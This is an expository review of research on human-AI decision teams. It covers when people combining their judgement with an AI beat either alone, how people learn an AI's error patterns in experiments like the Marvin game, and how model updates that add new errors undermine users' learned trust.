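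Some older research suggests that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than they do. Steyvers and Kumar point out that participants in those experiments chose only once between the algorithm and a human, and never learned the result. Later experiments that let people decide case by case did not find a general aversion to algorithms. People therefore seem able to act on what they know about an algorithm's errors, but laboratory experiments leave out many of the pressures that Lee describes.

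### What happens across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues provide the broadest test of whether combining people and AI improves performance. They analyzed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

They measured the effects with Hedges' g, which gives the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64, so AI usually helped people. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse), so they usually fell short of complementarity.

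The averages differ sharply between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments | Average effect compared with the better of person and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |

The figure for creating content is based on only 34 effect sizes. It is not significantly different from zero, but it is significantly higher than the figure for choosing among options. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

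Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it matters who is better alone because people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They compare two tasks from Cabrera and colleagues, in both of which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI. On classifying birds, they were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI.

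The bird result requires that kind of judgement, since mixing the two sets of answers at random would have given an accuracy between 73 and 81 per cent. The hotel result may not show a lack of it. If a person who is right 55 per cent of the time takes over 100 random cases from an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time, the team gets 18 fewer right on average. Taking over 22 per cent of the reviews at random would be enough to lower the team's accuracy to 69 per cent. The participants may have recognised the AI's errors at least as well as the bird-watchers did, and done worse only because their own answers were less accurate.

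These averages don't directly test the argument for learning an AI's errors, because most participants had little chance to learn them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the same 74 papers and finds that only 10 included conditions in which people found out the right answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice.

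The average effect was +0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without it, though neither is clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when people also saw explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. This fits the argument, but none of the experiments varied the feedback, so another difference between the studies could explain the contrast. In three studies with records of each case, Berger and colleagues found that people learned to follow a better AI only when the task gave them informative signals.

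The results of Vaccaro and colleagues also vary far more than chance would produce. In over 95 per cent of the systems a person made the final decision, and only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. These averaged +0.22, with an interval too wide to show whether dividing the work gives better results. The searches ended in mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since. If AI now outperforms people on more tasks, then more tasks resemble the experiments where combining the two did the most harm.

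### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

How many of an AI's errors a person could correct depends on the correlation between the errors of the two, written ρ. It is zero if the person is no more likely to err where the AI does, and it rises as their errors fall on the same cases. If the person's error rate is e_H and the AI's is e_M, the share of cases that both get wrong is

e_H × e_M + ρ√[e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M)]

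In the worked example, the person is wrong on 25 per cent of cases and the AI on 10 per cent. The table shows how many of the AI's 100 errors the person could correct at three levels of correlation.

| Error correlation | Both wrong, out of 1,000 | AI wrong and person right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 64 | 36 |
| 0.58 | 100 | 0 |

At a correlation of about 0.58, the person is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, so choosing between their two answers cannot be more accurate than always using the AI's.

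Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a stricter limit. They consider every rule that picks the team's answer using only the two members' answers and confidence levels. Above a certain error correlation, ρ*, no such rule can do better than the more accurate member. This is because two people, or a person and an AI, with strongly correlated errors tend to disagree on cases where neither has much evidence, so comparing their confidence is little help in telling which of them is right.

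For two equally accurate members who are right slightly more than half the time on yes-or-no questions, ρ* is about equal to their accuracy. Guo and colleagues also use this value for members who are right 75 or 80 per cent of the time, where it is no longer exact. They also say that nearly perfect members need almost uncorrelated errors, which contradicts their formula, in which the threshold ρ* rises with accuracy. The general idea is therefore more convincing than any particular value of ρ*.

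Guo and colleagues formed 4,000 pairs of a person and an AI model on an image-labelling task and combined each pair's answers by formula. In the 2,153 pairs below the threshold, the combination beat the better member by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the 1,847 pairs above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The threshold also falls as the number of possible answers grows. With 16 image categories, they predicted a threshold of 0.19 and observed 0.20.

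This limit applies to the rules that Guo and colleagues study, which use only answers and confidence. A doctor who takes over because a patient has stopped taking tablets is using a feature of the case, and this kind of knowledge about an AI's errors could help where comparing confidence doesn't. Guo and colleagues' result also doesn't cover discussion that leads to a new answer.

Guo and colleagues suggest that complementarity is rare because most human-AI pairs are above the threshold. But overlapping errors can explain only why teams fail to beat their better member, not why they do worse, since a team can always match that member by following it every time. In the experiments where the AI was better, teams did worse on average than the AI alone, so people must have replaced more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. They could have avoided that loss by overriding the AI less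 often, whatever the correlation.

### When the AI is far more accurate

In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains how the test works. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the information about each patient and releases it on request. The physician or AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to give a final diagnosis.

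MAI-DxO was right on 83 per cent of these cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), physicians were right on 36 per cent with reference materials and 22 per cent without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47.

With a gap that large, few cases are worth taking over. The AI was wrong on about 52 of the 304 difficult cases. If the physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI's, a physician with reference materials would be right on about 19 of those 52, and someone who always knew which of the two to believe could raise the score from 83 to about 89 per cent. The correlation between their errors can't be calculated from the average scores, but if it were as high as 0.34, the physician would be wrong on all 52 and taking over would gain nothing.

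A smaller gap between the AI's accuracy and people's leaves more room for people to improve results by taking over. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 per cent of emergency cases, against 55 per cent for physicians. If the model's errors were unrelated to the physicians', the model would be wrong and the physician right in about 18 per cent of all cases, three times the share in Microsoft's difficult cases.

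Even good knowledge of MAI-DxO's errors would help a generalist physician only a little. Suppose half of its 52 errors fell among 30 recognizable cases. The AI would be right on 4 of those 30, and a physician with 36 per cent accuracy would be right on about 11. If the physician took over all 30, the overall score would rise from 83 to about 85 per cent. The AI would be right on about 90 per cent of the other cases, so each one the physician took over by mistake would, on average, cancel the gain from more than two recognizable cases.

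The physicians' sense of difficulty might not help them find those cases. They did worse on the difficult set than on the emergency set, but the AI did slightly better on the difficult set. This is weak evidence because the two sets differ in other ways, but it does not support trusting the AI on ordinary cases and taking over the hard ones.

Taking over can also mean passing a case to someone else. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the physicians in the study were not specialists working together. If the 30 recognizable cases went to specialists who got 70 per cent of them right, the score would rise to almost 89 per cent. The generalist would then need to know which patients to refer, but would not have to diagnose them.

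A physician may also have information that the AI lacks. Michigan Public reports that the AI in its story worked from text alone, whereas clinicians also use images, sounds and nonverbal cues. Physicians lose much of that advantage in a simulated consultation, because they and the AI learn about the patient by asking the same Gatekeeper. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The researchers could then measure how often both are wrong about the same patient.

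Even when nobody available would do better than the AI, knowing where it is more likely to be wrong can change what the doctor does next. Suppose that acting on a wrong diagnosis does four times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, and that waiting is safe. Acting on the AI's diagnosis is then worthwhile only if it is right more than 80 per cent of the time. MAI-DxO's 83 per cent on the difficult cases is just above that threshold, so in any group of cases where it is noticeably less reliable than its average, the doctor should order another test before starting treatment.

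## Experiments in which people learn an AI's errors

Bansal and colleagues built a game to test whether people can learn an AI's error boundary from experience. Players decide whether each object on an assembly line is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer for every object, and the player either accepts it or clicks a "compute" button, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing.

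| | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | gain 4 cents | lose 16 cents |
| Compute | 0 | 0 |

With these payoffs, accepting was worthwhile only where Marvin was right more than 80 per cent of the time. The objects differed in visible features such as size, colour and shape. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random and did not expect players to work it out, so players could earn a high score only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

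Bansal and colleagues hired 25 players for each condition through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and paid them about $20 an hour on average. To exclude people who weren't really trying, they removed players whose scores were in the bottom quarter, which would leave about 19 of every 25. But this may also have removed people who tried hard and never found the pattern, so the results probably overstate how well people in general learn an AI's errors.

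### How one player found the pattern

Bansal and colleagues compared the average player's earnings in each round with those of an imaginary player who knew Marvin's error boundary. The gap was large at first, especially in rounds where Marvin was wrong, but it shrank with practice.

One player's choices show how this can happen. Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else, and the player could see three features of each object. Early on she accepted a wrong answer about a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and began computing small red circles. She kept accepting Marvin's answers about small blue circles, lost money on several of them, and eventually computed those too. Then she accepted another wrong answer about a small red circle, and only after that computed every small circle, whatever its colour. She made most of her mistakes before round 45.

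Bansal and colleagues inferred her beliefs from these choices. They call a belief over-fitted if it misses some of Marvin's errors, as "small red circles" does, and over-generalized if it includes cases Marvin gets right, as "all small shapes" would. The payoffs make one of these mistakes much more expensive than the other. Suppose the objects come in eight kinds (large or small, red or blue, circle or square) and ten of each kind pass by.

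| Where the player thinks Marvin is wrong | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circles (correct) | 60 | 0 | 240 |
| All small shapes (over-generalized) | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| Small red circles (over-fitted) | 60 | 10 | 80 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nowhere | 60 | 20 | −80 |

The over-generalized belief earns twice as much as the over-fitted one, but it may last longer. A player who wrongly accepts Marvin's answer about a small blue circle immediately loses 16 cents, while a player who computes the answer for a small square only misses a gain of 4 cents. Computing pays nothing whether or not Marvin was right, so the score doesn't show that accepting would have been better. Similarly, a doctor who enrols every young patient, whatever the readmission model recommends, might not discover the mistake, because the outcome never shows whether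 a patient needed the programme.

### Simple boundaries, extra features and Marvin's accuracy

Bansal and colleagues tested parsimony, or how simply a boundary can be described, by comparing formulas with one conjunction, such as "red and square", to formulas with two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". In case some features were easier to notice, they gave different players equivalent versions of each formula, such as "blue and circle" in place of "red and square". Players scored higher when the boundary had one conjunction.

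Scores generally fell as the number of visible features increased. With three two-valued features, there are eight kinds of object, and two of them are small circles, which differ only in color. With five features, there are 32 kinds, and eight of them are small circles, so a player sees each kind less often and has three irrelevant features to ignore instead of one.

For a given number of features, however, scores rose when the formula had more literals, even though the formula was longer. Bansal and colleagues explain that the errors become more specific. With three features and three literals, Marvin is wrong about just one kind of object, such as small red circles, and a player can memorize that without generalizing. The over-fitted belief in the earlier example would then be correct.

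But Marvin may also have made fewer errors in those conditions. If all eight kinds of object are equally common, the formula determines Marvin's accuracy, and therefore how much even a perfectly informed player can earn.

| Where Marvin is wrong | Marvin's accuracy | Best possible score on 80 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 160 cents |
| Small and circle | 75% | 240 cents |
| Small, red and circle | 87.5% | 280 cents |
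| Red and square, or small and circle | 50% | 160 cents |

Scores could therefore rise with the number of literals even if players learned every boundary equally well. Comparing one conjunction with two has the same problem, because the second conjunction adds a second group of errors.

Bansal and colleagues may have avoided this. Their software lets the experimenter set the AI's performance, so they could have shown objects from the error region more or less often to keep accuracy constant. They also conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance. But they don't give Marvin's accuracy in each of these conditions or say that they held it fixed as they added literals, so easier learning may not fully explain the higher scores. *Navigating AI Errors* lists an AI's overall accuracy and a person's understanding of its behaviour as separate influences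 on team performance. A fair comparison of error patterns has to hold accuracy constant while varying how well people understand the AI's behaviour.

The result for visible features is better supported. If the objects are evenly mixed, adding an irrelevant feature does not change the share of objects in the error region, so the best possible score stays the same. A lower score therefore suggests that players found the boundary harder to learn. However, the groups were small, and the paper shows these differences in charts without reporting statistical tests.

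### When Marvin can be wrong on either side

In the conditions described so far, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted the formula and right about all the others. Bansal and colleagues also tested three boundaries where the errors were partly random. Two were one-sided. Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the formula in one and 70 per cent in the other, and was always right about the rest. In the two-sided condition, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted and 15 per cent of those that didn't.

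The share of players who made the best choice rose to 100 per cent during the game with one-sided boundaries, but stayed close to 50 per cent with the two-sided boundary.

One reason is that many of Marvin's errors are on objects that don't fit the formula, and these errors look like evidence against it. If a quarter of the objects fit the formula, about 35 per cent of Marvin's errors in the two-sided condition are on objects that don't.

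The payoffs could also explain this result, a possibility Bansal and colleagues don't discuss. This table gives the average value of accepting Marvin's answer, calculated from their payoffs and error rates.

| Chance of error outside the region | Chance of error inside it | Accepting outside, in cents | Accepting inside, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 | −16 |
| 0% | 85% | +4 | −13 |
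| 0% | 70% | +4 | −10 |
| 15% | 85% | +1 | −13 |

In the two-sided condition, accepting an answer outside the region earns only 1 cent on average, because it gains 4 cents 85 per cent of the time and loses 16 cents the other 15 per cent. On 80 objects, 20 of them in the error region, a player who knew the formula could expect to earn 60 cents more than one who always clicked "compute". With any of the one-sided boundaries, that player would earn 240 cents more.

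Those earnings are also unreliable. A player who knew the formula and accepted 50 answers outside the region would have about a one in eight chance of losing money on them. The player might reasonably decide that accepting wasn't worth the effort, and would then look like someone who had learned nothing.

But weak incentives can't explain everything. Accepting Marvin's answer inside the region loses 13 cents on average, the same as with the 85 per cent one-sided boundary, which people learned. Cautious players would still have computed those objects, so if about half of them accepted Marvin's answers there too, they hadn't found the formula. An experiment could distinguish ignorance from caution by paying players for correctly predicting whether Marvin was right.

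For the one-sided boundaries, Bansal and colleagues point out that the 70 per cent condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players trusted it. They take this as a sign that randomness makes it harder to trust Marvin and to learn a correct mental model. But caution could also produce such rounds. Marvin was right about 30 per cent of the objects inside the error region, where accepting its recommendation loses 10 cents on average, so players who computed for those objects were following the best policy.

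### A button that is never wrong

The game tests almost only whether players know the error boundary. Players don't need to be able to spot defects, so a low score can't come from lacking that skill. This makes the result easier to interpret and supports the claim that people can learn a simple boundary from experience and use it to earn more.

The game also assumes that the person does better where the AI does badly, which is the most doubtful premise of the argument for learning an AI's errors. In terms of the acceptance rule, using the compute button gives the person 100 per cent accuracy but cancels the whole gain from being right.

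The players' lack of expertise may have made learning harder in one respect. They had no reason to expect Marvin to fail on small circles rather than large squares, so they had to search among arbitrary formulas, whereas a doctor who knows what the electronic record leaves out has a good idea of where to look for errors. On the other hand, the players had only a few visible features to consider and saw the result of each decision immediately, while a doctor may have hundreds of facts about a patient and wait a month for the outcome.

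Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could handle a slightly more complicated boundary if they had a scratchpad that recorded and summarized the errors they had seen. This would help with memory, which seems to have been part of the problem for the player who learned to compute small red circles but later accepted one again.

### Later experiments with other tasks

Three later experiments test whether people notice an AI's errors and act on what they notice. They use tasks that people can do for themselves or that resemble ordinary work with AI. None compares simple boundaries with complicated ones, or clean boundaries with random ones, so they can't confirm those parts of the 2019 results.

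Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then wrote their own instructions for new diagrams. Before each one, they bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what they thought this chance was worth.

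People who had seen one failure bid 27 cents on average, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21. If the tool were as reliable on the new diagrams as on the ten they had watched, a chance at 50 cents would be worth 45, 35 or 25 cents respectively. The bids moved in the right direction, but they fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, while the value fell by 20. Participants may also have bid low because writing instructions takes effort and they might have written them badly.

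Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, which was not a significant difference. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because such failures are more surprising.

This doesn't show that participants missed the pattern. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones. The new diagrams included two easier ones, four of middling difficulty and two harder ones, so the low and high bids would roughly cancel out in the average. Comparing each person's bids on simple and complex diagrams would be a better test of learning. Participants' guesses while watching would also be a better test, since they earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed.

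To explain their results, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between how well an AI's pattern of errors matches what people expect and how clearly people perceive that pattern. A calculator, for example, has abilities very unlike a person's, but people know what it can do. Anthis and colleagues propose an experiment in which the errors either depend on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, or occur at random. They expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors are hard to make out, and they expect this to affect reliance more than whether the tool fails on easy tasks. Such an experiment would come much closer to testing whether Bansal and colleagues' findings hold for generative AI.

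In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, with recommendations from a simulated AI that were wrong when 60 per cent of the cells were dark. Participants still misclassified some of these images, even though the AI's errors followed a clear pattern and they could do the task themselves. The table shows how often they misclassified them.

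| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI, with a warning about errors | 32% | 15% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

People who worked alone found these images easy, but those with the AI got about a third of them wrong in the first phase. The AI groups made few errors on the other images. When 40 per cent of the cells were dark, their error rates were 3 to 5 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for people who worked alone.

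Individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of almost 40 percentage points in both AI groups in the first phase. Some people must therefore have followed the wrong recommendations most of the time, while others mostly resisted them. The general warning made little difference at first but more in the second phase.

Marvin's players learned a similarly simple boundary, perhaps because they lost money each time they accepted a wrong answer. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that this was the reason. For example, Marvin's players had no opinion of their own about the object, whereas participants who classified cells could see the right answer for themselves, and many still followed the AI.

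People can also learn about an AI's errors from instructions instead of experience. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), Narayanan and Feigh of Georgia Tech asked 80 people to manage disaster relief in a city after a storm. Participants chose where to put food and a generator, with one AI advising on the food and another on the generator. Both AIs also supplied a combined map of flooding and areas to avoid. Each AI was right half the time.

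The researchers divided participants into four groups of 20, each of which did 12 tasks. Two groups worked with AIs that always gave identical maps, which were wrong in six tasks. The other two groups worked with AIs whose maps could conflict, and one of the maps was wrong in six tasks. Only one group in each pair received instructions about the inconsistency between the AIs and how it affected the maps.

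When the maps were identical, the instructions didn't significantly change the quality of decisions (p = 0.84). Participants had no correct map to turn to when the shared one was wrong, so knowing about the AIs didn't help them. When the maps conflicted, participants without instructions made better decisions on average (p < 0.01).

Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the unexplained conflict made participants without instructions more vigilant, while the instructions gave the others an "illusion of understanding". Participants without instructions opened more sources of information and took longer over each decision. Those with instructions agreed with the AIs more often, but were no better at agreeing only when the AIs were right. They also reported less mental effort when the maps conflicted. In practice, their speed might make up for some worse decisions, but the experiment did not penalize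 slow decisions.

This doesn't contradict the Marvin results, because the instructions explained why the AIs might disagree but did not describe an error boundary. The errors came in a random order that nobody could anticipate. A player who knows that Marvin fails on small circles can ignore the other objects, but a relief manager who knows only that the maps may conflict still has to check every map. Instructions that describe an AI's weaknesses only in general terms may therefore make people check less without helping them check the right cases.

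An earlier dissertation from the same university, Walsh's *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (2023), also found mixed results. Team performance improved when the person and the AI each had a model of the other, but when only one did, it sometimes improved and sometimes suffered.

Narayanan and Feigh argue that instructions help over time, but their results for conflicting maps don't show that informed participants learned faster than uninformed ones. When the maps conflicted, informed participants improved by about 1.03 points per task on a 100-point scale, a statistically significant trend, while uninformed participants improved by 0.57 points, which was not significant. The difference between the two rates, 0.46 points per task, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.57.

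## Updating and training models so that their errors stay predictable

When a developer replaces a model, what users have learned about its errors may no longer hold. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who works for a year with a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 95 per cent accuracy, and who learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new errors and may act on them.

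Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old model's 50 errors are all on the 300 younger patients, and the new model's 20 errors are all on the elderly ones. The doctor, deciding alone, is right for 90 per cent of patients.

| | Right about the elderly | Right about the younger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, doctor takes over younger patients | 700 | 270 | 970 |
| New model, doctor keeps the same habit | 680 | 270 | 950 |
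| New model, doctor accepts everything | 680 | 300 | 980 |

The better model costs 20 right decisions if the doctor carries on as before. It adds 10 if she notices the change and adjusts.

### The compatibility score

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. The full version of the study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), applies the idea to people who have built up expectations of an AI. The compatibility score of a new version h₂ with an old version h₁ is

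C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) × A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here A is 1 if the recommended action is right for case x and 0 if it is wrong, and the sums run over all cases. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. The following example has ten cases and two possible updates.

| Cases | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | right | right | right |
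| 8 | right | right | wrong |
| 9 | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |

Both updates raise accuracy from eight out of ten to nine. Update A keeps all eight of the old right answers, so its score is 8/8, or 100 per cent. Update B keeps seven of them and scores 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

Whether case 8 matters depends on the user. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if it makes no new errors on cases where a particular user trusted the old version. A doctor who always decided cases like number 8 herself would lose nothing from update B. The score counts every new error because a developer with thousands of users can't track when each of them trusts the model.

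An update can be harmful despite a high score. In the example of the 1,000 patients, both versions are right about 930, so the score is 930/950, or almost 98 per cent. The doctor still did worse, because every new error was on a patient for whom she relied on the model.

### What happened to players' scores

Bansal and colleagues tested updates with the Marvin game, in which players accept an AI's answer or pay to compute the right one. Each player saw 150 objects. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time for the first 75, and then an update raised this to 85 per cent. The researchers compared three kinds of update with no update at all:

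- In one group, the error boundary stayed the same.
- In the compatible group, the boundary narrowed, for example from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square", so Marvin made no new errors.
- In the incompatible group, the new boundary also had three features, but it included objects that Marvin used to get right.

Compared with players who had no update, those with a compatible update scored higher and those with an incompatible update scored lower, even though the incompatible update made Marvin more accurate. Scores dropped after the change and then settled as players learned the new boundary. The compatible and incompatible boundaries were equally long, so complexity doesn't explain the difference. The workshop paper shows the results as curves, without group sizes or statistical tests.

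The payoffs made this result likely. A player who knew exactly where Marvin erred could earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of only 0.2 cents. If the updated Marvin's errors all fell outside the region where it used to err, a player who still expected errors only in that region would drop to 0.2 cents per object. With the compatible update, the same player would still earn 3.2 cents.

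The experiment shows that an update that slightly improves accuracy can lose players more money than it earns them, at least for a while. If relearning cost a player 60 cents, it would take 300 objects to earn that back, but the game ended after 75.

### Penalizing new errors

Developers usually train a classifier to minimize log loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the right answer. This loss ignores the previous version. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call dissonance:

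L_c = L + λ_c × D

D equals L on cases that the old version got right and zero on all others. The weight λ_c sets how much compatibility counts. If λ_c is zero, training proceeds as usual. If it is 2, a loss on a case that the old version got right counts three times as much as the same loss on any other case.

They tried this on three prediction tasks: whether a convict will reoffend, whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a borrower will fail to repay. They trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, using logistic regression and a small neural network. This table shows the results without the extra term, averaged over 500 runs. Performance is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

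| Model | Task | Old performance | New performance | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | Credit risk | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Logistic regression | Hospital death | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Neural network | Hospital death | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

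The lowest score, 40 per cent, means that the new version lost 60 per cent of the old one's right answers. It could then match the old one's accuracy only if the old one was right less than about 63 per cent of the time. Either the old version was that weak, or the new one ranked patients better but was less accurate at yes-or-no decisions. Some of the incompatibility in the table may therefore be a loss of accuracy that the performance figures don't show.

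With the extra term, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance. Beyond roughly the middle of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced performance noticeably more. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a developer can at least choose a more compatible update without a significant loss of performance. They also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

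The penalty gives a new error the same weight for every user. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, with the aim of losing less accuracy for the same benefit. For a doctor who sees mostly elderly patients, the penalty could give more weight to new errors on elderly patients.

### Training for the team's result

A developer can also build the user's behaviour into training from the start. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), the aim is the highest team utility, meaning the value of the final decisions minus the user's effort. The method makes strong assumptions about the user:

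- The user either accepts the AI's answer or solves the case alone.
- A right decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and solving a case costs λ.
- The user is equally accurate, with probability a, on every case.
- The user believes the AI's stated confidence and chooses whatever pays best on average.

By the same acceptance rule, such a user accepts when the stated confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). In the main experiments the user is always right, solving a case reduces the payoff by 0.5 and a mistake has a payoff of −1, so the threshold is 75 per cent. Below that, the user solves the case and gets 0.5 whatever the AI recommends, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the payoff.

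That is why a less accurate AI can be the better partner. Suppose two AIs are each right as often as their confidence implies. The first is 95 per cent confident on 60 of 100 cases and 70 per cent confident on the other 40. It gets 85 cases right, and the team earns 74 points. The second is 95 per cent confident on 70 cases and 55 per cent confident on the other 30. It gets only 83 right, but the team earns 78 points.

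Bansal and colleagues trained the most accurate classifier they could, then retrained it to maximize expected team utility. These are the resulting changes for logistic regression on the four real datasets.

| Dataset | Accuracy, in percentage points | Expected utility per case | Empirical utility per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit risk | −24.7 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | −1.5 | 0 | −0.019 |
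| Hospital death | −0.4 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Reoffending | −17.0 | +0.015 | −0.020 |

Expected utility uses the probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Empirical utility uses only whether the final decision was right, so it is closer to what a user would receive. Empirical utility fell on all four datasets, and did so again with a neural network. Both measures rose together only on synthetic data.

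Bansal and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between two legitimate measures and defend expected utility as the standard for decisions under uncertainty. But their formula also gives overconfident classifiers higher scores. With these payoffs, a classifier that is right on 90 per cent of a group of cases scores 0.64 per case if its confidence is set at 90 per cent and 0.80 if it is set at 100 per cent. The user accepts the same answers and earns 0.80 per case either way. Some of the reported gain may therefore come from higher stated confidence rather than better answers, and a user who believes the stated confidence would be worse prepared for the remaining errors.

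Whether retraining helped on FICO depends on how utility is measured. The retrained classifier was uncertain about everyone, so the user had to solve every case, for a utility of 0.5. That is higher than the accurate classifier's expected utility of 0.487 but lower than its empirical utility of 0.575.

The expected gains shrink as the loss from a mistake grows. For hospital deaths, the gain fell from 0.066 to 0.008 when the loss rose from 1 to 3, and to zero when it rose to 5. At a loss of 5, the threshold for accepting an answer was about 92 per cent, so users would accept fewer answers. German credit was an exception, where the gain grew from zero to 0.118. Gains were also smaller with more skilled users. On the FICO data, the gain was 0.133 when the user was right 80 per cent of the time and 0.013 when the user was always right.

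These experiments involved no people, so they don't show that this training method would help real users. The argument that accuracy isn't the only thing to train for still holds, because the arithmetic with 100 cases requires only a threshold.

### Language models that change often

The 2019 experiment had one update, but language model developers release new versions often. Researchers who compare versions use the term "negative flips" for cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips, as a share of the old version's right answers, equal 100 per cent minus the compatibility score.

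*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of commercial models. Xu and Wu asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the chance of a right answer changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

| Update | Test | Change in average, in points | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
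|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Answers to some questions got worse in every row, even where the average rose. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models did neither almost perfectly nor very poorly, so everyday use would probably show fewer changes.

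A user would struggle to notice these changes from experience. Xu and Wu also simulated a single try with each version. Only 87 of the 202 reliable declines appeared as a right answer followed by a wrong one. There were 175 such flips in total, so half of these apparent declines were something else, often chance.

Whether an answer counts as an error also depends on who or what uses it. The instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format. A person reading the answers might see no decline, while a program that requires an exact format would fail more often.

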